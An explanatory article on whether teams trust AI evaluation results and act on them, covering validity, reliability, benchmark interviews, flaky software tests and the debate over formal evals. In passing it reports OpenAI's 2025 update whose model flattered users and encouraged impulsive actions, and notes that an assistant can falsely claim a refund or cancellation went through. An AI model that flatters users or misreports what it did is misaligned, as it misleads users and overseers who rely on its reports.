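# Trust in AI evaluations and whether teams act on the results

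## What does it mean to trust an evaluation?

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It consists of a set of inputs, a way of running the system on them, and a rule for scoring what the system does. Companies that develop AI models use evaluations to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Companies that build products on those models use evaluations to check whether a change improved the product or made it worse. Most such products now use large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. A model can give different answers to the same request, so trying a few requests by hand gives a developer only a rough idea of how the system will respond to thousands of users.

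An evaluation affects a product only through the people who read its results. They may believe or doubt a result, rightly or wrongly.

### A support assistant and its 200 conversations

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model. The assistant can look up orders, cancel them and pay refunds. It follows a prompt, a page of standing instructions that the shop's team wrote. Whenever something changes, the team tests the assistant on 200 stored conversations. With the old prompt, it handles 168 correctly, a pass rate of 84%. After an engineer rewrites the prompt, it handles 174 correctly, or 87%. The team now has to decide whether to put the new prompt into use.

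*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, names most of the parts. Each of the 200 conversations is a task, a single test with fixed inputs and a definition of success. One attempt at a task is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message and every tool call (each time the assistant used other software, such as the refund system). A grader assigns the mark, and can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model, known as a model judge.

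The guide sketches a scheme for grading how an assistant handles a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Ordinary code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and did not exceed 100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A model judge decides whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The code has to check the shop's records as well as the transcript, because an assistant can say a refund is on its way when no refund exists.

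The marks add up to the score, and the team compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. Suppose the shop's team has agreed that a new prompt goes live only if at least 85% of the conversations pass. The old prompt, which predates the rule, falls two conversations short of that threshold, and the new one exceeds it by four.

A product evaluation tests the whole application, including its prompt, tools and model. A benchmark is a published evaluation that many parties use to compare models. *AI Evals* is a guide by two instructors who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. It uses the example of a shop's order-cancelling assistant to explain why a benchmark cannot replace a product evaluation. The shop needs to know whether the assistant picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before announcing it. A high score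 on graduate-level science questions gives little information about either, because the benchmark has no access to the shop's systems.

### What else a team looks at before a launch

Running the assistant on stored conversations is an offline evaluation, a test done before users see the new version. It is rarely the only evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a faulty update to ChatGPT, lists the evidence it was then collecting before each launch. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also spent long sessions with the new model to get a feel for its behaviour, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. Finally, small A/B tests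 gave different versions to different groups of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The shop can do all of this on a smaller scale, and each kind of evidence can turn up something the 200 conversations miss. A support agent who chats with the new version for an afternoon may find it curt. Someone playing a fraudster may talk it into refunding an order that never existed. An A/B test could compare how many customers write in again about the same problem, which is closer to what the shop cares about than any pass rate. But A/B tests take days or weeks, as Anthropic notes, and they give little information about why a number changed. Offline evaluations can run on every change without affecting customers, but they can create false confidence if the stored cases do not resemble real use.

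### Construct, measurement, criterion

When someone on the team says the evaluation "doesn't work", they can mean several things. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build products on language models, distinguishes three parts of an evaluation that the complaint could be about. The construct is the quality the team wants to know about, here something like good customer support. The measurement turns that quality into data, here through the graders and the 200 conversations. The criterion is the standard for what counts as good enough, here 85%. A team can get any one of these wrong while the other two are fine.

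Even when it is settled what an evaluation should measure, the result can depend heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic's guide describes two ways to summarise repeated trials, by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds or by the chance that all of them do. If an assistant succeeds on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then over three attempts the first figure is about 98% and the second about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad suggestions may reasonably care about the first figure, but a shop whose customers each expect a correct answer should care about the second.

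Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from the social sciences a fuller account of how a vague idea becomes a number. It starts from a background concept, which is all the meanings that people attach to a phrase such as "good support". Someone narrows this to an explicit definition, for instance that the assistant resolves the problem within the shop's policy and explains the result in plain words. From the definition the team builds instruments (marking instructions, code checks, a rule for adding up the marks), then applies them to produce measurements. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets more people debate it. For example, the shop's support staff probably have better views than its engineers on whether a polite and correct refusal of a late refund counts as good support, and they don't need to read any code to give them.

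"Criterion" has a second meaning in the literature on testing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses it for an outside outcome that a score ought to correlate with, such as performance after deployment. For the shop, that could be the share of customers who have to write in again. "Threshold" is a clearer word for the standard a score must meet.

### Validity and reliability

The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations, quoted by Shepard (2016), define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The shop's 87% may be good evidence that the new prompt handles refunds better, but if none of the 200 conversations contains a threat to sue, it is no evidence that the assistant can deal with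 a customer who makes one. Wallach and colleagues likewise conclude that AI teams have to examine validity again whenever they use a measuring instrument in a new context.

Construct validity, a narrower term, means that a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. If the shop's model judge passes any reply that ends politely, the score measures politeness. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, illustrates external validity with a customer-facing application, whose tests should approximate actual use in format, style and difficulty.

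*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as the consistency of scores across occasions of testing, editions of the test, and raters. The shop's team could check all three by running the same 200 conversations again tomorrow, drawing another 200 from the same customers, and giving the same transcripts to a second grader. If any of these changes the pass rate by five points, a rise of three points means little, because a net gain of six conversations could be due to chance.

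Human graders can be unreliable too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. The study attributes much of the disagreement to different clinical schools of thought. The experts were in effect judging the responses by different standards, so asking them to be more careful would not have helped much.

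*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) restates the usual rule in psychology that high validity requires high reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a less obvious example. Language models rated people for depression on a list of items, and each rater's marks agreed well across items (a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect consistency). But across raters, that agreement had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well the ratings identified depression. A model can mark every item from one overall impression, and that impression can be wrong. By contrast, raters whose marks held steady when the researchers reworded the instructions tended to be more accurate, with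 a correlation of 0.71. If this carries over to customer support, the shop learns more by rewording its model judge's instructions and regrading than by checking whether marks for empathy and clarity rise together.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A team trusts an evaluation result when it relies on that result to make a decision. The result is trustworthy when it is valid and reliable enough to support the decision. A team can easily trust a result more or less than it deserves, because people believe numbers for reasons unrelated to the quality of the test. For example, an engineer who rewrote a prompt may believe its 87% score because they want the rewrite to have worked.

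| | The result supports the conclusion | The result does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| The team relies on it | The shop ships a better prompt | The shop ships a worse prompt and thinks it is better |
| The team disregards it | The shop throws away a real improvement, or misses a real warning | The shop avoids a mistake but still needs other evidence |

Ignoring a bad evaluation is sensible. When Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce the computations in scientific papers, a researcher at the company questioned the score and examined the test. According to Anthropic, the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, the model scored 95%. The researcher's team had also moved the model to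 a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act on a task), so the bugs do not account for the whole increase, but the 42% still greatly understated the model's ability.

Believing a bad evaluation does harm, as OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update shows. The company launched the new model because the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The model turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had miscalculated a score, but none of the evaluations that decided the launch tracked sycophancy, so good scores on them could not show that the model's behaviour was fit for release. The company also had a sound warning from some expert testers, who reported that the model felt slightly off, but it gave more weight to the numbers.

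A team's trust in an evaluation should therefore match the quality of the evidence behind it, because a team that learns to believe a wrong dashboard is worse off. Teams have few outside standards for judging that quality. In 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Doubt seems common among practitioners. *AI Evals* offers readers five descriptions of their situation, and one is "I don't trust my eval scores", though this reflects what two teachers hear from their students and doesn't measure how widespread the doubt is.

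### From a score to an action

A trustworthy evaluation result may change nothing even if everyone believes it. Five conditions must hold before a result leads to a change in the product: the team must notice the result, believe it, know its cause, have the authority to act, and act. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of results would lead to a change (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

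Suppose that in most of the 26 conversations the new prompt still fails, the assistant tells customers that it has cancelled their order before the order system confirms it. Because the score of 87% is above the 85% threshold, perhaps nobody reads the failures. An engineer who does may decide that the grader is too strict, since most of the cancellations go through a few seconds later. Even if the engineer accepts the finding, the cause could be the prompt, the model or a slow order system, and each needs a different fix. In 17 of their 19 interviews, van der Maden and colleagues encountered this difficulty in getting from a result to a fix.

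Somebody must also have the authority to act, and the engineer who understands the fault may have no power to hold back a release. At OpenAI, a bad result on the main safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress. Two equally clear failures could therefore have quite different consequences, depending on which group the test belonged to. After the April episode, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch too. Even with that authority, someone at the shop must still set aside other work, make the repair and run the 200 conversations again.

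How much a team needs to know about the cause of a problem depends on what it plans to do. To undo a change, it needs to know only that the change caused the problem. OpenAI began a full rollback of its update three days after completing the release, while it was still working out what had gone wrong. The shop could likewise return to its old prompt without knowing why the new one failed. But if the old prompt also announced cancellations too early, going back would not help, and the team would have to find the cause.

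## What do teams do with evaluation results they do not trust?

Teams that doubt an evaluation usually keep running it, but they use it for smaller decisions. They may use a doubtful score to shorten a list of candidate models or to decide whether to look for a bug, but base the decision to launch on something else. Most of the evidence for this comes from interviews, in which people describe their own conduct and may make it sound more careful than it was. Research on ordinary software tests is more quantitative and suggests that people who get unreliable results for long enough start to ignore real failures too.

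### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

In *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or had decided against using them. Eight worked on products (including a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist), eight did research, and three worked on policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few thought a score was enough to make a decision.

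Teams seemed to give low scores more weight than high ones. One product scientist said that when a score dropped, colleagues went back to find their mistake, sometimes late at night, so that they could swap in another version of the model before release. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But the product scientist reported getting "very nervous" when people proposed a launch because of a good benchmark result.

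Teams can reasonably act on a fail and give little weight to a pass if a general benchmark tests abilities that are necessary for a product but far from sufficient. Suppose that 95% of the models good enough for the online shop's support assistant would pass the benchmark, and that 60% of the models that aren't good enough would pass it too. If a model starts with an even chance of being good enough, a pass raises that chance to 61%, while a fail cuts it to 11%.

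The interviews don't all fit the pattern. A software developer had watched people make minor code changes because of benchmarks but had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one. By that account, a low score doesn't stop a model either. In the appendix, the researchers count 10 interview passages in which a benchmark result directly decided something, 14 in which it influenced a decision, and two in which it had no influence. One person can supply several passages, and the count doesn't separate decisions to stop from decisions to launch, so the claim that low scores stop models rests on a few vivid accounts.

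There was a sharper difference between academic research and other work. In research, a higher score was often the goal. One interviewee said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and a doctoral student said the aim was to "just push the number higher". People in product and policy had to ask whether a better model was good enough. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from those scores whether to rely on the models now or wait for 95%, and the scores would look quite different if people scored 60% on the same questions.

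### Why people run benchmarks they do not believe

Hardy and colleagues explain this behaviour with a theory from research on information technology, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which Venkatesh and others published in 2003. It names four things that determine whether people adopt a tool:

- performance expectancy, the belief that the tool will help them do the job;
- effort expectancy, how easy they expect it to be to use;
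- social influence, the sense that people who matter think they should use it;
- facilitating conditions, the belief that the organisation and its technical systems support its use.

Public benchmarks do well on the last three because they are easy to run, they mostly come with the necessary code, and everyone reports them. But they fell short on performance expectancy, because the interviewees in product and policy did not believe that benchmarks gave them enough information to be helpful. The venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to "propaganda". Someone with these doubts may run a benchmark because customers or reviewers expect to see it, and then choose a model on other grounds.

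The researchers did not measure the four factors separately, so the study uses the theory to organise what people said but doesn't really test the theory. Still, the theory implies that a company that makes its evaluations easier to run, or requires every team to run them, may be working on factors that are already adequate. Teams would still ignore the scores if they learned nothing from them about their own product.

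Several interviewees responded by building private benchmarks from their own use cases. The chief technology officer's company instead checked its models by hand, because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for an automatic test. Interviewees in all three groups wanted people to try out models, in addition to running tests. Paid human graders are expensive, so in practice developers did most of this hands-on checking.

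### Adding other evidence

Doubt about evaluations was also common inside Microsoft, where *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied teams that were putting language models into products. The study drew on interviews with 26 engineers, managers, data scientists and researchers, and on a survey emailed to 12,878 people who had contributed to repositories containing language-model code. Fewer than 3% responded (332 people), and only 182 of them went on to the questions about language models. People with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to the company as a whole.

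Of those who answered, 65.6% said that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often took several attempts to tell a real problem from a random one. Nearly half (49.7%) reported a large gap between offline metrics and live measurements. Yet 50.6% had tried model judges for subjective qualities such as fluency, and almost all of them found the judges at least somewhat useful (47.3% of all who answered, against 3.3% who did not). If the same people answered both questions, at least one in eight found model judges both useful and unreliable.

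Interviewed teams let a model judge mark outputs first, then have a person review the marks. They also rely more on what happens after launch. Every team used canary releases, which give a new feature to a small group first and widen or withdraw it depending on how it behaves. Some also added fixed rules that block certain outputs, or alarms for when something looks wrong. These measures don't make the offline score more accurate, but they limit the damage when a team acts on a wrong score.

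Some of the same teams trusted their tools too much. Nahar and colleagues found teams using model judges for questions that an ordinary program answers better, such as whether generated code follows the rules of its programming language. One interviewee counted the model's own training as a layer of protection against bad outputs, just as a filter would be.

Researchers choosing a model for their own work can also consult leaderboards, which publicly rank models by benchmark score or by people's votes. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, five of them doctoral students. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as "weak priors", rough first guesses that shorten the list of models to try. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one estimated that these drove 90% of choices. Most then tried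 the model on their own tasks.

The paradox in the paper's title seems weaker on inspection. The paper's chart of themes records this sceptical stance in six of the eight interviews, but the use of leaderboards as a filter in only three. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. It is also consistent to doubt leaderboards and still use them as a rough guide. A better reason for concern is that the recommendations people trusted most may themselves be based on leaderboards or launch announcements, in which case people who follow a colleague's tip are relying on the same evidence they doubt.

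Some researchers also reported social pressure from reviewers. All three who worked in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best-ranked models. Those who worked on human–computer interaction or on computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

### Going back to gut feeling

Some teams give up on their evaluations. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025), which draws on consulting work with more than 30 companies, describes teams that build an evaluation system, gradually lose faith in it, and go back to deciding by gut feeling and anecdote. According to Husain, they lose faith either because the scores don't match what they see in production or because the evaluations become too complex to interpret.

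Some scores miss users' real problems. Husain recalls teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. The second cause, complicated results, is harder to avoid because a complicated result may be accurate. A product scientist interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that the team rarely reports a single number, since one measure often rises while another falls, and that this "drives a lot of the developers nuts". A single score would be easier to read but would hide the trade-off.

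Husain observed this as a consultant and doesn't say how many of the teams lost faith. Companies that hire a consultant probably have more trouble than most, and Husain also has a stake in the subject because he teaches a course on evaluation. The first cause has some independent support, since many of the Microsoft respondents reported a gap between offline and live results. Teams can also end up relying on gut feeling when they do trust a result. The teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed often believed a result but could not turn it into a fix.

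Teams can regain confidence in an evaluation, but it takes work. Husain worked with Honeycomb, a software company, on a model judge for a feature that writes database queries. It took three rounds of revision before the judge agreed with the company's own expert more than 90% of the time.

### What unreliable tests do to software developers

Programmers had a version of this problem long before chatbots. They call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another although nobody has changed the code. Large software projects run their tests automatically whenever a developer submits a change, a practice called continuous integration, so a flaky test can raise many false alarms in a week. According to *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), flakiness accounted for 84% of the cases at Google in which a passing test began to fail after a change.

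Developers say flaky tests wear down their trust. The 335 professionals surveyed in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) worried less about the computing resources needed to repeat tests than about losing trust in the outcomes. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 73% of the developers surveyed said a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that some developers abandoned their continuous integration system or moved to another.

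*Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) came closest to measuring whether false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. In its survey, which drew 170 responses, developers rated how strongly they agreed that flaky tests make them more likely to ignore failures that could be genuine. On a scale from 0 to 3, agreement averaged 2.32 among developers who encountered flaky tests at least monthly and 1.96 among those who encountered them less often. This was the largest gap between the two groups across the eight effects surveyed. Developers in the first group also took no action more often after finding a flaky test (1.40 against 0.91, where 0 means never and 3 means often) and tried to repair it less often (2.23 against 2.64).

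Frequent false alarms may teach people to stop looking at them, which would explain these figures. The cause could also run the other way, because a team that doesn't repair its flaky tests will see more of them. All the answers were self-reported, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time to see which came first.

Ignoring test failures may lead to more crashes for users. *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, a study by Rahman and Rigby, compared versions of Firefox by the number of crashes that users reported. Versions that passed every test had a median of two crash reports. Versions with flaky tests had a median of 514 among trial (beta) releases and 234 among full releases. The medians for versions with failing tests of any kind were similar, at 508 and 291. Developers excuse flaky failures most readily, but these were almost as bad a sign as any other failure.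 Ignored warnings probably don't explain the whole gap. A version with many changes is likely to fail more tests and crash more often, however developers respond to the results, and a version with few users will produce few reports.

Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, examined what a team would miss if it routinely dismissed unreliable, or flaky, tests. They applied programs that predict which tests are flaky to 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. A team that ignored every flagged failure would have missed about 76% of the real faults that the tests had caught, even though 99.2% of the tests that the programs flagged really were flaky.

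Both figures can be true because real faults are rare. Suppose a set of tests produces 10,000 false failures and 100 real ones. A program that flags 9,840 of the false failures and 76 of the real ones as false is right about 99.2% of the failures it flags, but it hides about three-quarters of the real ones. Better predictions would not solve the whole problem, because a generally unreliable test can still find a real fault. In Chromium, tests that were flaky at other times revealed more than a third of the faults.

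When Haben and colleagues trained a program to judge individual failures, the share of real faults that it wrongly dismissed fell from 76.2% to 20.3%. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) found that flaky failures are often very repetitive, so a developer can compare a new failure with recorded false alarms. Similarly, a team that doubts an AI evaluation can read the transcripts of the failed tests before blaming the grader.

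An evaluation that gives consistent results isn't necessarily a better one. A contributor to Google Testing Blog's *Where do our flaky tests come from* (2017) found that very stable sets of tests caught far fewer bugs than flakier ones, and suspected that stabilising a test tends to "neuter" it. This is one person's analysis, but the explanation is plausible because the parts of a program that fail intermittently are also hard to test consistently.

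### Where the comparison with software tests breaks down

When ordinary software occasionally fails a test, the test or the machine running it is often at fault. With a language model, occasional failures may accurately reflect what customers will experience. If a shop's AI assistant cancels the wrong order on one test attempt in ten, about one in ten customers who make the same request will have the wrong order cancelled.

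Rerunning failed tests, the usual remedy for flaky ones, would hide real failures in an AI evaluation. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build through if any attempt succeeds. Under that rule, an assistant that handled a refund correctly only half the time would pass about 98% of the time (1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 0.98).

Even in ordinary software, test failures that people distrust sometimes reflect real faults. A participant in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) described intermittent failures caused by memory problems in the product itself. People dismissed the failures as flaky tests, and the faults showed up at customers' sites.

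Programmers also expect every test to pass, so they treat a single failure as an alarm. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier guide by Husain, which says that for AI products the "pass rate is a product decision". One of the Microsoft interviewees complained of engineers who saw 63 failures on a benchmark and wanted to bring the number to zero, when the failures only showed the limits of the system. Engineers who expect zero failures will see an alarm on every run. It would be sensible for them to learn to disregard it, but they could then easily miss an increase from 63 failures to 90.

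Research on flaky tests mostly counts false alarms, but AI teams also have to worry about false reassurance, as with OpenAI's flattering model. The software studies therefore support the general idea that people stop heeding a source that is often wrong, but their percentages don't apply to AI evaluations.

### The argument over whether product teams need evaluations

In 2025 the doubts turned into an open argument about whether teams that build on language models need formal evaluations. Boykis (2025) called it a "very vigorous debate" in *Walking around the app*. Part of it concerned a claim that Anthropic had built Claude Code, its programming assistant, with "no evals". In September, Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach their evaluation course together, discussed the claim in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode.

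The case for doing without evaluations is strongest when the builders are also expert users. Engineers who make a coding assistant can use it all day, know what other engineers want from it, and are likely to notice quickly when it gets worse. Real use keeps producing situations that nobody thought to include in a stored set of tests. Tests also go out of date. A policy researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues valued hands-on, "vibes-based" judgement because it was more or less the only method that a new kind of model would not make obsolete. Even Husain, who favours evaluations, says that off-the-shelf metrics can be worse than none because they give teams a false sense of progress.

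But most builders are not their own users. The shop's engineers don't know what it is like to be a customer with a missing parcel, and engineers at a health company may not know which answer would alarm a nurse. Informal testing also can't be repeated exactly. When a team changes its prompt or moves to a new model, any behaviour may change, so someone has to check all of it again. Without stored cases and a scoring rule, they check whatever they remember.

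Counting failures can also help teams identify problems that they had noticed only vaguely. Husain describes Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment-rental business, whose staff annotated dozens of conversations and found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when people gave dates in forms such as "two weeks from now". They wrote tests for those failures and raised the assistant's success rate with dates from 33% to 95%. GitHub Copilot is an even closer counterexample to Claude Code, because both are coding assistants. By Husain's first-hand account, Copilot's developers put early work into a system that checked the model's code against the existing tests of many public projects, which let them run thousands of experiments.

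Boykis takes a position in between, arguing that a team serious about its AI features should at least check the live system's output every day, and that offline testing is optional, to be added if the team has the resources. This is good advice for a small team, but some companies can't simply read the output. Privacy rules at Microsoft keep developers from seeing many customer conversations, so a few teams have a model judge read them and report only a rating. These teams can't check even their live system without a grader they trust.

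Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an evaluation. Summify's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025), a summary of a podcast discussion from that December, places vibe checks and rigorous tests on a single scale of feedback, ordered by effort. If daily use by expert engineers counts as an evaluation, hardly anyone builds without one. The remaining dispute is over when a team should record its judgements as tests it can rerun.

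A team can wait longer if its members are good judges of the product's output and mistakes are easy to see and undo. The shop's assistant does badly on all three counts. Its engineers are not its customers, a customer who receives too large a refund may never mention it, and the money is hard to get back. The examples on both sides are also all successful products. Other teams may have worked the same way and failed, but podcasts are less likely to cover them.

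### What distrust and guesswork cost

The most widely reported burden is manual work. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents reported spending manual effort on testing. Some teams had skipped automation to move quickly and ran into drawbacks later. Much of this work recurs, because people need to judge the same conversations by eye again when the model changes.

Ten of the 26 Microsoft interviewees mentioned bugs that had reached users because of inadequate testing or overlooked cases. One engineer said their team had been "caught off guard" several times, for example by a feature that printed out all of its hidden instructions. Better evaluations might have caught some of these bugs, but the study did not compare teams that tested more with teams that tested less.

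Distrust can also delay improvements. Several researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed waited weeks or months before trying a newly top-ranked model, until other people had adopted it. Once they found a model that worked well enough, they tended to keep it for later projects. This protects them from hype, but they go without a better or cheaper model in the meantime.

The cost of making tests trustworthy again is easier to find for ordinary software than for AI evaluations. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) cites an industrial case study in which developers spent 1.28% of their working time repairing flaky tests, at a cost of $2,250 a month. Haben and colleagues describe a system at Apple that scored tests by how erratically they behaved, which helped cut flakiness by 44% while reducing the faults detected by less than 1%. Repairing an AI evaluation probably costs more, since a doctor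 or a lawyer may have to decide the right answer.

However, a single repair can fix more than it first appears to. *Systemic Flakiness* examined 810 flaky tests from 24 software projects and found that 75% belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together, which averaged 13.5 tests each. Tests in a cluster often shared a cause, so one repair could fix many of them. The same may be true of a doubtful AI evaluation. If the shop's grader misreads refunds paid in two instalments, correcting the rule for those refunds would fix every mark it had made wrong.

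## Does the score measure what the team cares about?

Even if the shop's repaired grader marks all 200 conversations correctly, the pass rate can still be a poor guide to the quality of customer support. To turn "good support" into a percentage, the team had to choose the conversations, a way of marking them and the test conditions. It may have left out something it cares about with each choice.

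### From good support to a number

The team starts by choosing tasks. The easiest conversations to collect come from customers who stayed in the chat until the end, so the tests may leave out customers who gave up and called instead.

The team then needs a metric, a rule for turning each conversation into a score. Suppose it picks a ready-made "helpfulness" metric, in which a model judge rates how helpful each reply seems. If the assistant tells a customer that it has cancelled an order and that the refund will arrive by Friday, the judge will probably give the reply a high score. But the judge can't check the order system, where the order may still be open.

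Test conditions also differ from real ones. In the test, the order system always responds at once, and the customers in the stored conversations never change their minds halfway through or send a photo of a broken kettle. Finally, the team assumes that a result from 200 conversations holds for all of its customers.

Husain saw teams celebrate a higher helpfulness score while their users struggled. Those teams could have gone wrong at any of these steps. At the shop, an engineer could raise the score just by telling the assistant to be warmer and explain more. Customers whose cancellations failed would get a kinder message but still receive the parcel they had tried to cancel.

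A better metric won't help much if the tests don't resemble real requests. In the invented figures below, every conversation is graded correctly and passes only if the assistant solved the customer's problem.

| Type of request | Test conversations | Share of real requests | Pass rate, old prompt | Pass rate, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and delivery questions | 140 | 40% | 80% | 95% |
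| Cancellations | 40 | 35% | 80% | 75% |
| Refunds | 20 | 25% | 80% | 50% |

With the new prompt, the overall pass rate rises from 80% to 86.5% on the test conversations but falls from 80% to about 77% with real customers. This happens because the prompt does better on the questions that are most common in the test and worse on the cancellations and refunds that make up most of the assistant's work.

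### How well published benchmarks do

Academic benchmarks often have the same weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and two rounds of screening left 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts divided up these articles and answered 21 questions about each.

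About 78% of the articles defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. In 61% of the benchmarks, the quality had several parts. If a benchmark for AI agents tests whether a model can work out what the user wants and produce output in a fixed structure, a single low score doesn't show which of the two the model failed to do.

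Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only invented ones. In 12% of benchmarks, all the questions came from data that happened to be easy to get, and in another 27%, some of them did. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of using such data with a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

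Most of the benchmarks (81%) were scored at least partly by exact matching, which gives credit only when an answer is identical to the reference answer. This suits arithmetic but would be useless for most of the shop's conversations. Just over half of the articles (53%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These counts depend on expert judgement. Forty-six of the articles had two reviewers, whose agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own. And a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never showed that it was. Still, the reviewers found at least one weakness in nearly every article, and their disagreements are unlikely to account for all of those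 findings.

The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- define the quality, its limits and its parts;
- keep unrelated abilities, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of the quality;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination, when a model has already met the questions in training;
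- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the benchmark as a measure of something that matters.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. But its creators also presented it as a way to study reasoning, and solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. A GSM8K score is therefore better evidence of a model's ability in school mathematics than of its logical reasoning in general.

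Some of this can be tested with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from psychology. Measures of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). The shop could compare its empathy score with reply length and with the support staff's own ratings of empathy across a dozen versions of the assistant. If the score follows length more closely than it follows the staff's ratings, it is probably measuring length.

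### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

An automatic metric can miss much of what a team wants, even in programming, where a computer can run the code and check what it does. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a *Research Update* in August 2025 that compared automatic scores with a manual review of the same kind of work.

Its staff took 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written for them. It passed all the tests for a task in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way.

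METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project's shared code without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of these still had a fault in its core function, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each of the four up to standard, about a third of the time the original task took.

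So the 38% was roughly the share of tasks on which the agent had got the main logic working, and a manager who read it as the share of tasks that people no longer had to do would have been badly wrong. Documentation and formatting problems were about as common in the submissions that failed the tests as in those that passed, so passing seemed to indicate little about whether a submission met the other requirements, though four passing submissions are too few to be sure.

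The size of the gap would differ elsewhere. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and a small company might have accepted some of the code. METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the code. The agent also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a colleague could have told it to add the missing documentation.

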